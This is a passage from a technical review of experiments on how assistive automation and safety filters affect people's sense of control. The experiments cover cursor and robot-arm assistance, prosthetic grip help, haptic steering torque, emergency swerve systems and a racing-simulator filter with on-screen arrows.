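Wen and colleagues think that people judged their control partly by their results. In their statistical model, help raised the ratings only through better performance. The model can't prove that better performance raised the ratings, because people who felt in control might have steered better. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) avoided this problem in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* by leaving success mostly to luck. Their participants steered a dot, which responded after a delay, to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial counted as a success. Participants reported more control after successes, although the steering had been practically identical.

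The same thing can happen with a person's own body movements. *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* (Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people traced a path with one hand while a delay or a one-kilogram weight on the wrist disturbed their movements. Participants felt more in control when the displayed object appeared halfway between where their hand was and where it should have been.

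### How much help people will take for their own work

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, the help was either on or off. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied its strength. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. Without telling them, the computer shrank their errors by a fixed percentage:

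shown position = α × target position + (1 − α) × participant's position

With α at 0.9, a participant who was 100 pixels off saw an error of 10 pixels. With α at 1, the cursor followed the target perfectly and the joystick had no effect.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated their control higher with 33% help than with none. Their ratings at 66% were not reliably different from those without help, and at 100% they were lower. In a second experiment, another 30 people reported no reliable loss of control at 80%, 85% or 90%, but a clear loss at 95%. Participants' ratings of their own performance kept rising with more help and were highest at 100%, when the participants contributed nothing.

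Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution from operators may be enough to preserve their sense of agency while keeping most of the benefit of automation. That may be true, but it would be a risky rule for design because people correct their steering by looking at their errors, and at 90% help the screen shows only a tenth of each error. In the sample recordings, the participant's real position, which the screen did not show, strayed farther from the target as the help increased. If the help had suddenly stopped, the screen would have shown those errors at full size.

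Coyle and colleagues also tested stronger and weaker help with a mouse, this time using binding. Their program pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with a strength of 0 (no help), 3 (mild), 6 (medium) or 9 (strong). At the strongest setting, the pointer kept moving towards the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. Each time the 24 participants hit a target, they heard a beep after a varying delay and estimated the length of the delay. On average, they underestimated it by about 17 milliseconds without help and 16 with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 with medium help and 5 with strong help. Only the change from mild to medium help was statistically reliable.

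Coyle and colleagues describe this as a possible "tipping point", below which a computer can help without reducing people's sense of agency. The evidence for it is modest. The shift was about 26 milliseconds, people's estimates varied widely, and the overall test was at the usual threshold for significance. People were also estimating the time between hitting the target and hearing the beep, and the program played no part in that interval.

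Perhaps more usefully, participants' comments showed that they had noticed something different about the mouse even when the help was mild, yet their binding stayed as strong as before. So a correction doesn't have to be hidden to leave the immediate feeling of control intact, at least when it is small and takes people where they are already going.

Success may affect binding as well as ratings. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them more or less control. Binding weakened as control decreased when participants missed, but not when they hit the target. In a flight simulator, however, Berberian and colleagues found that binding weakened steadily as the computer took over more steps of avoiding another aircraft.

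### What happens when people know about the help

Inoue, Takeda and Kimura tested in 2017 whether this effect depends on participants not knowing about the help. Ueda and colleagues report that ratings of control still went up when participants were told about it, so they credited themselves with an improvement they knew the computer had contributed to. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* traces the pattern back to Metcalfe and Greene, who found that people's ratings of control closely followed their scores even when they knew that outside factors largely explained those scores. In one version of their game, players had to catch falling letters, and the computer counted near misses as catches.

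These experiments count against the argument that disclosure must reduce people's feeling of control. Instructions before a session work like a standing notice, and here they left that feeling largely intact. They also didn't give people an accurate idea of their own contribution, which is one of the main things critics of silent correction want from a notice.

Binding may be more sensitive to such knowledge. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall, which Limerick and colleagues describe, participants and a hidden partner pressed silent keys to cause a tone, and the experimenters told participants who had caused it. With a human partner, binding occurred whoever had caused the tone. When participants believed that their partner was a computer, there was no binding, even for tones they were told they had caused themselves. Disclosing a safety filter would have a real drawback if knowing about it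 weakened people's feeling of control over all their commands, since the filter leaves most of them unchanged. But pressing a key for a tone is very different from steering, where a person sees the machine respond from moment to moment.

A signal can also create an unwarranted feeling of control. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to stop a moving circle near a goal by pressing a key. They told participants that in some trials the circle would stop by itself, whatever they did. This happened in 86% of trials. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when the person pressed the key. The flash did not affect where the circle stopped, but participants felt more responsible for stopping it when it flashed. A dashboard light that merely acknowledges the driver's input could mislead drivers in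 the same way, so adding signals to a car does not necessarily keep drivers better informed.

### When help makes people feel less in control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, got nearly the opposite result from Wen and colleagues. They had 24 people guide a robot arm to an object with a joystick, while a computer blended in its own command, which always pointed straight at the object:

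output = α × robot + (1 − α) × user

The joystick set the arm's speed, so the blend changed only its direction. At α = 0 the person alone controlled the direction, and at α = 1 the computer did, though the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick.

Participants made pairs of attempts and said which had more help, or whether the two were equal. When α differed by 0.1, most said that the attempts were equal. When it differed by at least 0.2, more than half answered correctly. The threshold for noticing a difference therefore seems to lie between 0.1 and 0.2. Participants averaged three correct answers out of five.

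This threshold is hard to apply to other machines because the same α can produce very different corrections. Suppose the person and the computer command equal speeds in directions 90 degrees apart. With α at 0.2, the arm moves about 14 degrees away from the person's direction. If the two directions are only 30 degrees apart, the same α shifts the arm by about 6 degrees, and if they are the same, there is no correction. A safety filter makes no correction most of the time and may then make a large one. The participants were also looking for differences, so a driver watching traffic would probably miss more.

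Ratings of agency fell as α rose. Participants agreed less with statements such as one saying the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". They also tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer path, with a correlation of 0.52. Weaker help would both lengthen the path and leave the person with more control, so the correlation doesn't show that inefficiency itself makes people feel in control.

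A lower sense of agency did not necessarily make the help unwelcome. In another part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial. Their average setting was close to full automation in about 20% of attempts, and they chose no help at all in about 5%. In just over half, the average was at or near 0.5, but the dial started there and participants often left it unchanged, so this is weak evidence of what they preferred.

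Differences between the tasks likely explain why these results differ from Wen's. When the computer ignored a key press in Wen's task, the dot carried on, and the added delay made it hard to match any response to a particular press. In Collier's task, the robot arm moved in a direction the participant had not chosen, and no added delay obscured the mismatch. The comparator model predicts a weaker sense of agency in that case.

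Skill probably matters too. A dot that responds 700 milliseconds late is hard to steer, and people who finished sooner because of the help could easily think they were steering well. Collier's participants had already practised moving the arm to the same can, so they had a better idea of what the joystick should do, and a slightly shorter path was a less obvious sign of success.

It is harder to explain the contrast with Ueda, who used nearly the same formula and found no loss of felt control until α exceeded 0.9. One possibility is that Ueda's participants wanted the cursor to be exactly where the computer was pulling it, while Collier's participants wanted to reach the can but may have preferred a different route from the computer's. Collier's participants also knew about the help, and the experimenters had just asked them to judge how much of it there was. Inoue's results suggest that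 knowing about the help would not lower the ratings by itself, but paying attention to it might. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, it isn't possible to say how much each difference matters.

People's sense of control can closely follow their actual share of it, even without a physical robot. *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* reports a cursor experiment in which sense of agency differed greatly between every level of control tested. People therefore can't be expected to overlook lost control in general, but they seem most likely to do so when a machine responds slowly and the task is hard. Ueda and colleagues suggest that because a tanker responds so slowly to the helm, its operator might tolerate even more automation than their participants did.

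### Help that people can feel

Some prosthetic hands have no motors. The user opens and closes the hand by moving the opposite shoulder, which pulls a cable, and feels the grip through the same cable. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, built a simulator of such a hand and asked 20 people without limb differences to catch a slipping virtual object by tightening their grip. A robot also tightened the grip after a delay of 0 to 600 milliseconds. Davis and colleagues had told participants about the help and let them practise with it.

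Immediate help shortened the object's slip by an average of 25 centimetres, and help after 500 milliseconds shortened it by 2.5 centimetres. Help after 600 milliseconds made no measurable difference. Participants noticed the help at every delay and always felt less in control than they did without it. Among the assisted conditions, their sense of agency was highest at delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds, close to the typical unassisted reaction time of 380 milliseconds. Some participants described help at these delays as "natural" or "synchronous".

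Davis and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wen and Inoue to the cable, which made it obvious when the robot was acting. Participants could also control the unassisted hand well enough to feel responsible for what it did, so better performance could add little to that feeling. *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks* likewise reports that physical help from a robot lowered the sense of agency under every assistance strategy tested.

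People lost the least sense of control when help arrived at the same time as their own reaction, but help timed this way was much less effective than immediate help. This is a problem for safety filters, which often have to act before the person has seen the danger, when a correction will feel least like the person's own action.

Participants also believed that the help at 600 milliseconds had improved their performance, although it had not. They credited the robot with catches they had made themselves, whereas Ueda's participants had rated themselves highly for work the computer did. Someone who sees or feels every correction may therefore still misjudge how many were needed, and may come to rely on the filter too much.

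### People steer differently when a computer helps

Many assistance programs treat a person's command as a direct sign of what the person wants, as if the person would give the same command without help. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested that assumption with a game in which 24 people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball, which could cross the window in under a second, into bubbles. In one round they steered alone, in another the computer supplied half of the command, and in a third the computer steered and used their key presses only to guess which bubble they wanted.

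Players changed their methods according to how much the computer helped. Without help, they aimed precisely. When the computer did half the steering, many headed for a cluster of bubbles and left the details to it, and one player said they "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". In the third round, some pressed keys at random. The recorded key presses confirmed that players changed direction less as the computer did more.

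In a second study, 30 people in a public walkway used a robot arm to grab one of two cups of sweets, while the program pulled the arm towards three points where there were no cups. They succeeded in 35% of their first attempts. Within four attempts, 23 of them had grabbed a cup. The other seven did so later, after Aronson and Short had weakened the pull and slowed the robot for those who were struggling. People succeeded slightly more often with practice, so they were learning to compensate for the misdirected help.

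If a car blends its own steering with the driver's, the driver may learn to turn the wheel farther to make the same turn. The log would then show a large correction, even though the driver got the turn they wanted. This complicates the use of logs and of measures based on the gap between command and result. If an update removed the blending, the same driver would turn too sharply until they adjusted again.

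This kind of compensation does not work against a firm limit, such as the robot's speed cap near a wall. An operator may instead learn to hold the stick fully forward and let the filter set the speed, much as the players left accuracy to the computer. That habit becomes dangerous if the filter is off or has not detected the wall.

The experiments with helpful assistance gave people little chance to discover such dangers. Coyle and colleagues chose a task in which the computer was very unlikely to misidentify the person's intention, and in Wen's and Ueda's experiments the computer always had the right target. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes in Ueda's study, half an hour in Wen's and two hours in Davis's, and mistakes led only to a slower or worse result. A driver who feels comfortably in control after 20 minutes of hidden help may feel differently after the car steers the wrong way once,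 or may have lost some skill after a year.

*Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 online participants on how outside help affects people's judgements of their own ability in tasks such as remembering facts. People judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to use it. A safety filter usually can't wait, and asking for permission would defeat its purpose, so drivers may be especially likely to mistake its work for their own skill. However, recalling a fact is not much like steering a car. A more direct test would be to give drivers hidden help for several weeks, switch it off in a safe setting, and compare how well they expect to drive with how well they actually drive.

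## Simulator experiments on corrections felt through the controls

People who used the simulated prosthetic hand could feel the robot helping, and they felt less in control because of it. Many engineers still want people to feel corrections through the steering wheel or joystick, partly because people can notice a push without looking away. Drone pilots in a simulator preferred a safety filter they could feel to a silent one. In emergency steering, where drivers have a second or two at most, forces on the wheel have helped much less.

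### From a difference to a push

The joystick that Zhang and colleagues used in 2019 pushes on a drone pilot's hand in proportion to the gap between the pilot's command and the nearest safe one. Suppose the drone is flying at 1 m/s towards a tree and the pilot pushes the stick to command 2 m/s. The computer calculates the acceleration this would take, say 2 m/s², and the closest safe acceleration, which might be braking at 1 m/s². The difference is 3 m/s², so if the designer has chosen half a newton of force for each m/s², the joystick's motors push the hand back with 1.5 newtons. If the pilot gives way until the stick is commanding only 0.5 m/s, the command matches the safe one and the force disappears. If the pilot holds the stick still, the push continues and grows as the tree gets closer. The drone follows the stick or, in designs with a filter, the safe command.

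People can react to forces felt through the controls with their muscles as well as by thinking about them. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) explain in *Haptic shared control* that a person can ignore a force by staying relaxed, resist it by tensing opposing muscles, or amplify it by actively giving way.

### The case for sharing the wheel

Abbink and colleagues use "haptic shared control" for designs in which the person and the computer both apply force to the same control, and the control's position is sent directly to the machine. The person therefore feels every change to the command, as with a mechanical steering column, and can resist it as long as the designer keeps the computer's force below what a human arm can produce.

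Abbink and colleagues base their case on four guidelines from earlier research on automation. People should always remain in control, though they may feel or start gradual shifts of authority. They should get continuous feedback about what the automation does and where its limits lie. They should also interact with it continuously, and should perform better or work less hard as a result. A motor on the steering wheel could meet all four guidelines. In a driving study they cite, by Griffiths and Gillespie, forces on the wheel improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand on drivers by about 29%.

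Deciding how hard the motor should push is difficult. Drivers may struggle to resist a strong force when the computer is wrong, but a weak force barely helps. Abbink and colleagues found that designers mostly set the strength by trial and error.

Abbink and colleagues criticize designs in which the computer adds its own input to the person's. Their example is an aircraft control stick, but a by-wire safety filter does something similar. They argue that people can't easily tell what the computer is contributing and will probably come to understand the vehicle's handling less well, which would hurt them if the automation failed. This was a prediction, since nobody had studied the long-term effects. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that there was also little evidence about overreliance and loss of skill with the design they prefer.

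### The same filter with and without a force

A fair test of announcing a correction keeps the correction the same and changes only the signal. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021) did this in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*. Twelve people flew a simulated drone through a small forest with 45 trees and photographed four targets. Each made four flights with no help, four with an advisory force, four with a silent filter, and four with the same filter plus a force. The experimenters told them that they might feel forces in some flights, but did not tell them in advance about the filter or anything else about the conditions.

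Pilots crashed in 26 of the 48 flights without help and in 8 of the 48 with the advisory force. No flight with a filter ended in a crash, whether or not the pilot could feel the filter.

Pilots' commands were closer to the safe ones when the filter was combined with a force than when it was silent. Pilots ranked this combination first on all five questions, including which method they liked best, which made them most aware of the surroundings, and which they would choose for a safe flight. The silent filter came second overall, but the advisory force came second for awareness.

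The closer commands are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the force pushes the pilot's hand towards the safe command. Even a pilot who had learned nothing would give closer commands with a relaxed hand. A more informative test would be to switch the force off after an hour and see whether these pilots still gave safer commands than pilots who had flown with the silent filter.

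The rankings don't have this problem, but they show only which method pilots preferred, not by how much. Pilots also rated each method separately after flying with it. Their ratings of how well the drone's motion matched their intentions did not differ reliably between the four methods. So there was no clear sign that pilots noticed the silent filter changing their commands, although with 12 pilots the study could easily have missed a difference.

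The 2019 study suggests that the kind of force matters too. In it, 12 people flew a drone along a virtual hallway, and the drone always obeyed them. Out of 96 flights with each method, 23 failed without any force, 3 failed with a force towards the nearest safe command, and 25 failed with an older kind of force that pushed pilots directly away from the most dangerous obstacle. The older force also acted whenever a wall was close, even if the drone was hovering safely, while the newer one acted only when the command was unsafe. Either the direction or the timing of the force could therefore explain the result. In any case, feeling that something is dangerous doesn't necessarily make people fly more safely.

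### Torque and override in an emergency

*Road-departure prevention in an emergency obstacle avoidance situation* (Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues, 2014) is the closest comparison for cars. The researchers asked 30 drivers in a simulator to swerve round an obstacle at 50 km/h, through a gap 2.5 metres wide, without hitting the pylons or leaving the road. A computer, which had no data about the pylons, predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and responded if the car was about to leave the road.

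The drivers first drove without support, then tried three systems in random order. One applied an advisory torque, or twisting force, to the steering wheel. Another, a by-wire override, corrected the angle of the front wheels without any signal in the steering wheel. The third combined the two.

| System | Runs that left the road | Runs that hit pylons | Average effort rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 52.9% | 29.5% | 12.7 |
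| Torque only | 57.5% | 20.3% | 11.3 |
| Override only | 0.95% | 43.3% | 10.5 |
| Override and torque | 0.48% | 44.4% | 11.9 |

The advisory torque changed the forces drivers exerted on the wheel but had no significant effect on the wheel's angle or the car's path. Katzourakis and colleagues think people in an emergency carry out a manoeuvre they have already decided on and pay little attention to new forces. The override almost eliminated road departures, but drivers hit the pylons more often.

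The torque and the override differed in authority as well as in what drivers could feel. Drivers could resist the torque, but they could not steer the car off the road against the override. This result therefore does not show that silent corrections work better than announced ones. Comparing the override alone with the override plus torque is a better test of the signal's effect, and those results are nearly identical. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two systems gave the steering wheel a slightly different feel in normal driving. But it suggests that, in this manoeuvre, a signal in the steering wheel made little difference to where the car went.

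The torque was also weak. The researchers limited it to 0.5 newton metres for each radian (about 57 degrees) of correction at the steering wheel. If the correction was 5 degrees at the front wheels, and the steering wheel turned 16 times as far, the driver would feel about 0.7 newton metres. In early tests, drivers had found stronger torques "authoritarian", so the researchers dropped them. A stronger torque might have kept more cars on the road, but it would have been closer to an override.

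The pylon hits show how an override can confuse drivers. To swerve round an obstacle, drivers normally turn the wheel one way and then almost as far the other way. The override began the second turn for them. Some drivers apparently made their usual second turn as well, went too far towards the pylons, and had to steer back. The researchers had explained the systems beforehand and let drivers practise each one six or eight times, but neither this preparation nor the torque prevented the confusion.

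Drivers reported less effort and time pressure with the override alone than with no support, but practice could explain the difference because the unsupported runs always came first. Drivers' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between systems, even though the override prevented most road departures and increased collisions by a smaller amount.

Forces on the wheel can work better when drivers have time to use them. For his thesis *Driver Steering Support Interfaces Near the Vehicle's Handling Limits*, Katzourakis (2012) tested a system for fast cornering. Steering normally becomes lighter just before the front tyres lose grip, and his system exaggerated this change. He asked 25 drivers in a simulator and 17 on a wet test track to drive round a circle as fast as they could. With the system, they stayed closer to the intended path at practically the same speed, and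 reported less mental and physical demand. On a circle, drivers can feel the change, ease off and feel the result, which isn't possible in a swerve lasting a few seconds.

### Warnings just before the car steers

A brief warning might help drivers accept an automatic swerve or stop a mistaken one. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested this idea in three experiments, described in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*. Each driver faced an obstacle that appeared too late to avoid by braking. In a separate test, drivers with an automatic system also faced a false alarm, in which the car swerved for no reason. The researchers counted a false alarm as controlled if the car strayed less than 0.85 metres.

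| Experiment | System | Drivers who avoided the crash | Drivers who controlled the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: simulator, strong torque | No warning | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| | Two tugs towards the swerve | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| | Beep | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2: test track | Driver could resist | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| | Car briefly ignored driver | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 3: simulator, car ignored small resistance | No warning | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
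| | One tug towards the swerve | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| | Vibration | 13 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

All the drivers without automatic steering crashed. In the first experiment, the car applied up to 9.9 newton metres to the steering wheel, far more than in the study by Katzourakis and colleagues. Many drivers still held the wheel tight or steered against the correction, and the crash counts did not show that either warning helped.

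The tugs looked more useful in the false alarm, where six drivers kept control after the tugs and one after the beep. Hesse and colleagues report this difference as significant, but a two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.06, just above the usual threshold. Neither warning differed reliably from no warning. Unlike the beep, the tugs could be felt and indicated a direction. The third experiment compared the tug with a vibration, which drivers also felt but which gave no direction. In the false alarm, the car strayed 1.69 metres on average after the tug, 1.97 after the vibration and 1.80 with no warning. Direction seems to help a little, but all 42 drivers still left their lane.

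In these experiments, whether drivers could override the steering mattered far more than warnings did. On the test track, drivers who could resist the car's steering stopped it every time it was triggered by a false alarm, but they also hit every real obstacle. When the driver's steering input had no effect for half a second, almost all drivers avoided the obstacle, but none controlled the steering triggered by the false alarm.

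In the third experiment, drivers could take back control by steering more than 22 degrees against the car. All of them did so during the false alarm, but it took them about 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 19 metres. Drivers could feel the correction and refuse it, but not in time, so notice and a right of refusal may be of little use at high speed unless the system makes very few mistakes.

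The drivers did not know the purpose of these experiments. The researchers had told them that the first was about distraction and that the second was a trial of by-wire steering. Drivers who knew that the car might swerve by itself might have reacted differently. The warnings came less than a second before the swerve. Hesse and colleagues could not test earlier warnings, because drivers would then have avoided the obstacle themselves, leaving no emergency to study.

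### Feeling a correction before it happens

At Stanford University, Balachandran, Brown and colleagues designed a warning of this early kind, which they describe in *Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance Using a Model Predictive Control*. Their by-wire car has a program that repeatedly plans the next 30 steps of steering. It follows the driver for as long as it can and intervenes only when the car would otherwise hit something or lose stability. If an obstacle is far away, the first steps of the plan match the driver's steering, but later steps do not. The car uses this future disagreement to produce a torque now:

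torque = K × (planned steering angle at step k − driver's current steering angle)

If k is 0, the driver feels the torque only when the car begins to correct the steering. With a larger k, the torque starts earlier but fluctuates more, because predictions further ahead are less certain. Balachandran and colleagues found that values between 4 and 10 worked well. If the driver responds to the torque, the plan and the driver's steering match again, and the car may never have to intervene.

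The test used a real car travelling at 7 m/s, with obstacles that appeared suddenly in its lane. The program had the obstacles' positions in advance, so drivers felt the torque through the steering wheel about 3.5 seconds before a possible collision, before they could see the obstacle. The published data come from one driver, who made one run with the torque and one without. With the torque, the driver turned earlier and more smoothly.

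The approach is appealing because drivers get a chance to change their own command before the car changes it for them. But two runs by one driver are weak evidence of how well it works. An early torque will sometimes warn of a correction that would never have happened, for example when the driver has already seen a parked van and is about to steer round it. This test could not show whether drivers would learn to ignore such warnings.

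People will probably disagree about how early and how strongly they want to feel such a force. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) propose a way to let users decide. The pilot flies a drone, watches a replay, and marks at a few moments how much force would have felt right. Software estimates the preferred force for the other moments and adjusts two settings, one for the drone's distance to an obstacle and one for its approach speed. A pilot could ask for early, strong pushes near pedestrians and gentle ones near walls. In simulation and with real equipment, the adjusted forces came closer to what users had asked for.

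This lets people influence how the system communicates, and it could replace some of the trial and error that Abbink and colleagues found. Leaving such choices to the pilot is only as safe as leaving the flying to the pilot, because here the force is advice and the drone does whatever the pilot commands. If the same two settings also controlled a real filter, a pilot who asked for gentler pushes might unknowingly get later corrections too, so the settings for the signal and the filter would have to be separate.

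*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm whose own movement serves as the signal. The arm blends the operator's command with its own and also changes how readily it responds. When the software's estimate of the operator's goal is uncertain, the arm moves sluggishly in directions that don't fit that estimate. When the estimate is more certain, the arm pulls towards the goal. A similar mechanism resists movement towards positions where the arm would become hard to control. In three scenarios, operators performed better, agreed more with the robot and had a better experience than with ordinary blending.

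These results are mostly about reaching goals, so they apply only partly to safety filters. The sluggishness and the pull that signal a correction also change the robot's movement, so part of the improvement may come from this additional help rather than from the operator's better understanding.

### The burden of touch

*Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, by Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026), describes in detail the drawbacks of touch signals for the people who receive them. The system did not alter any commands, so the study is about signals in general rather than corrections. Twelve people used a simulated robot gripper to move cubes that broke if squeezed too hard and slipped if squeezed too little. Wristbands used air pressure or vibration to signal a secure grip and warn of an imminent break.

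The choice of signals made no significant difference to how many cubes people moved, dropped or broke, but they were more frustrated when vibration signalled a secure grip than when air pressure did. People gripped too lightly because they wanted to avoid the sudden pulses of air, which one participant compared to a racing heartbeat felt in the wrist. A driver might similarly steer to avoid a filter's unpleasant signal rather than the danger, and become more timid than safety requires.

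People had trouble telling the two messages apart when both used vibration. Drivers have a similar problem when they can't tell a lane-keeping motor from a rut in the road. The combination participants liked best was steady pressure for a good grip and vibration for a warning. Delays also caused problems. One participant relied too much on the warning pulse and broke cubes while waiting for it.

Huang and colleagues then compared their preferred combination with no feedback, coloured highlights on the gripper, and pressure on the fingertips. In a one-handed task, participants performed about equally well in all four conditions, probably because they could see everything they needed. The wristbands were clearly better in a two-handed task, where participants had to watch one gripper while the other held a slippery container. The wristbands reduced workload, made participants more aware of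 what was happening, and were the most popular option. Touch signals may likewise be most worth the added burden when a driver or pilot is busy looking at something else.

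## Experiments on displays, sounds and explanations that report a correction

Unlike a push on the steering wheel, a screen can give the reason for a correction, but an arrow on it may make drivers look away from the road. Researchers at Princeton showed arrows on the screen whenever a safety filter changed a racing driver's commands, but they did not test the filter without the arrows. The US road safety regulator compared drivers who got a signal with drivers who got none, in a simulator of cars that brake single wheels to prevent a skid. Those who got a signal did no better, and those who heard a sound left the road about twice as often.

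### Arrows in a racing simulator

Oh and colleagues had 83 people drive a virtual BMW racing car round the Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda to overtake. They divided the drivers into three groups with similar experience. 29 drivers had a smooth, minimal-change filter, 29 had a last-resort filter, and 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their group's filter, if any, then another five without help.

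The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the ten-minute session and the last-resort filter during 19.7%, but the smooth filter made smaller changes, averaging 0.184 against 0.305. Steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1, so turning the wheel from fully left to fully right counts as a change of 2.

The averages may or may not include the time when the filter was idle. If they include it, as the study's charts do, a typical correction was about 0.61 with the smooth filter and 1.55 with the last-resort one. If they cover only the corrections, the two filters changed the drivers' commands by almost the same total amount, and the smooth filter mostly spread the changes out.

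After each session, drivers rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race." Those with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, who felt less in control than they had when driving alone. Drivers without a filter gave the highest ratings, but these were not significantly higher than the smooth group's. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise agency. This conclusion is a bit strong, since a study with 25 to 29 people per group can easily miss a modest loss.

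The smooth filter also kept failures close to zero, and drivers using it left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. It did slightly better than the last-resort filter, though the difference could be due to chance. So the study is good evidence for gentle corrections over abrupt ones, at least in a racing game.

### The group that was missing

Both filters displayed arrows, so every driver with a filter got event notices and the study can't show what the arrows did. Oh and colleagues also gave all the drivers, including those without a filter, the same vague standing notice that they might receive AI assistance in the ten-minute session. This was sensible because people may drive or feel differently if they merely believe that a computer is helping. A fourth group, with the smooth filter and no arrows, would have separated the effect of the correction from the effect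 of announcing it.

The arrows complicate the comparison between the two filters. Larger corrections produced longer arrows, so drivers with the last-resort filter both experienced rougher corrections and saw them displayed more prominently. They may have felt less in control because the car overrode their commands, or because the screen made the overrides so obvious.

There is little sign that the arrows helped drivers understand the filter. Oh and colleagues asked the drivers whether the assistant's actions made sense to them and reported no significant difference between the groups, although 25 of the drivers had no assistant and saw no arrows. The questions may partly explain this result, because answers to the two statements about whether the actions made sense were only moderately consistent with each other. Answers to the two statements about predictability had a consistency score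 of 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The last-resort filter got significantly worse ratings for predictability, but this low consistency makes it hard to know what those ratings mean.

Drivers could also learn the wrong lesson from an accurate arrow. The smooth filter tried 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and an emergency command instead of searching every possible command for the closest safe one, because a wider search had led to worse safety when the filter's learned estimate of danger was slightly off. If a driver enters a corner too fast and the emergency command is to brake hard and steer farther left, every mixture adds some braking and some steering to the left, even if braking alone would have been enough. The driver would see both arrows and might conclude that the steering had been wrong, when the only mistake was the speed.

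Drivers in every group also saw coloured arrowheads on the track that advised them where to accelerate and where to slow down. A driver who had just passed a row of red arrowheads could guess why the filter was braking. The same correction arrow would be harder to interpret on an ordinary road without these arrowheads.

### A measure of agency that ignores announcements

Besides asking drivers how they felt, Oh and colleagues calculated how much the filter changed their commands:

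input modification = ‖driver's input − final input‖

If a driver sets the steering to 0.6 and the throttle to 0.8, and the filter sends 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, and the input modification is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. It is 0.5 whether the screen shows two arrows or nothing, and whether or not the driver knows the car has a filter.

An announcement can affect the score only by changing what the driver does next. If the driver sees the arrows and eases off to 0.3 and 0.4, the input modification drops to zero, which by this measure means full agency. The score stays at 0.5 if the driver understands the arrows but keeps pushing because they want to go faster. Giving in therefore improves the score equally whether the driver found the arrows informative or annoying.

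This matters when designers use the measure to tune a filter. Oh and colleagues tested ten settings that controlled how quickly the car could use up its safety margin, with a computer driving for ten minutes per setting. Settings that forced the filter to act earlier made the ride smoother but changed more of the driver's input. The researchers gave equal weight to input modification and two measures of smoothness, and found that the best setting was the one they had already chosen by trying the simulator themselves. The procedure makes sense for choosing a setting, but designers can't use it to decide whether to display arrows, because a computer driver doesn't look at the screen.

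A signal that reports a correction can change drivers' ratings, but an arrow showing the correction may lower them, so a designer who wants high ratings has a reason to hide corrections. A better test of whether drivers understand the safety filter would be to ask them to predict what it will do at a corner they have not driven yet.

### Five minutes without the filter

The final session tested whether drivers had come to rely on the help. In an appendix, Oh and colleagues compare each driver's last lap time in the three sessions. The drivers who never had a filter got faster from session to session. Both groups with filters were at their fastest while they had help, slowed down when they lost it, and ended up slightly slower than the group that had practised without a filter.

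None of these differences was statistically significant, and the measure is noisy. Most groups took more than three minutes per lap on average, so a five-minute session usually allowed only one complete lap. After a crash, the simulator put the car back on the track at a standstill, so a single mistake could ruin a driver's time.

Overreliance may explain the pattern. Drivers may have braked late during the ten minutes because the filter would brake for them, and so never learned where to brake. But they had also just lost help they were used to, and may have needed only a few laps to readjust. A longer final session could distinguish between these explanations, because drivers who only needed to readjust should improve within a few laps, while drivers who had never learned where to brake would take longer.

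The arrows might have reduced or increased overreliance. They showed drivers every correction, including how much earlier they should have braked, so an attentive driver could have learned from them. But they also showed that the filter was reliably active, which might have encouraged drivers to depend on it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows may change behaviour in unintended ways, and suggest adding cues that appear before the filter has to act, so that drivers can make the correction themselves.

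### What stability control corrects

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has studied signals for a correction that most drivers have probably experienced without thinking about it. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems*, the 2006 proposal to make the system compulsory, explains how it detects a skid. The car measures its speed and its sideways acceleration, and from these it calculates how fast it should be rotating:

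expected turning rate = sideways acceleration ÷ speed

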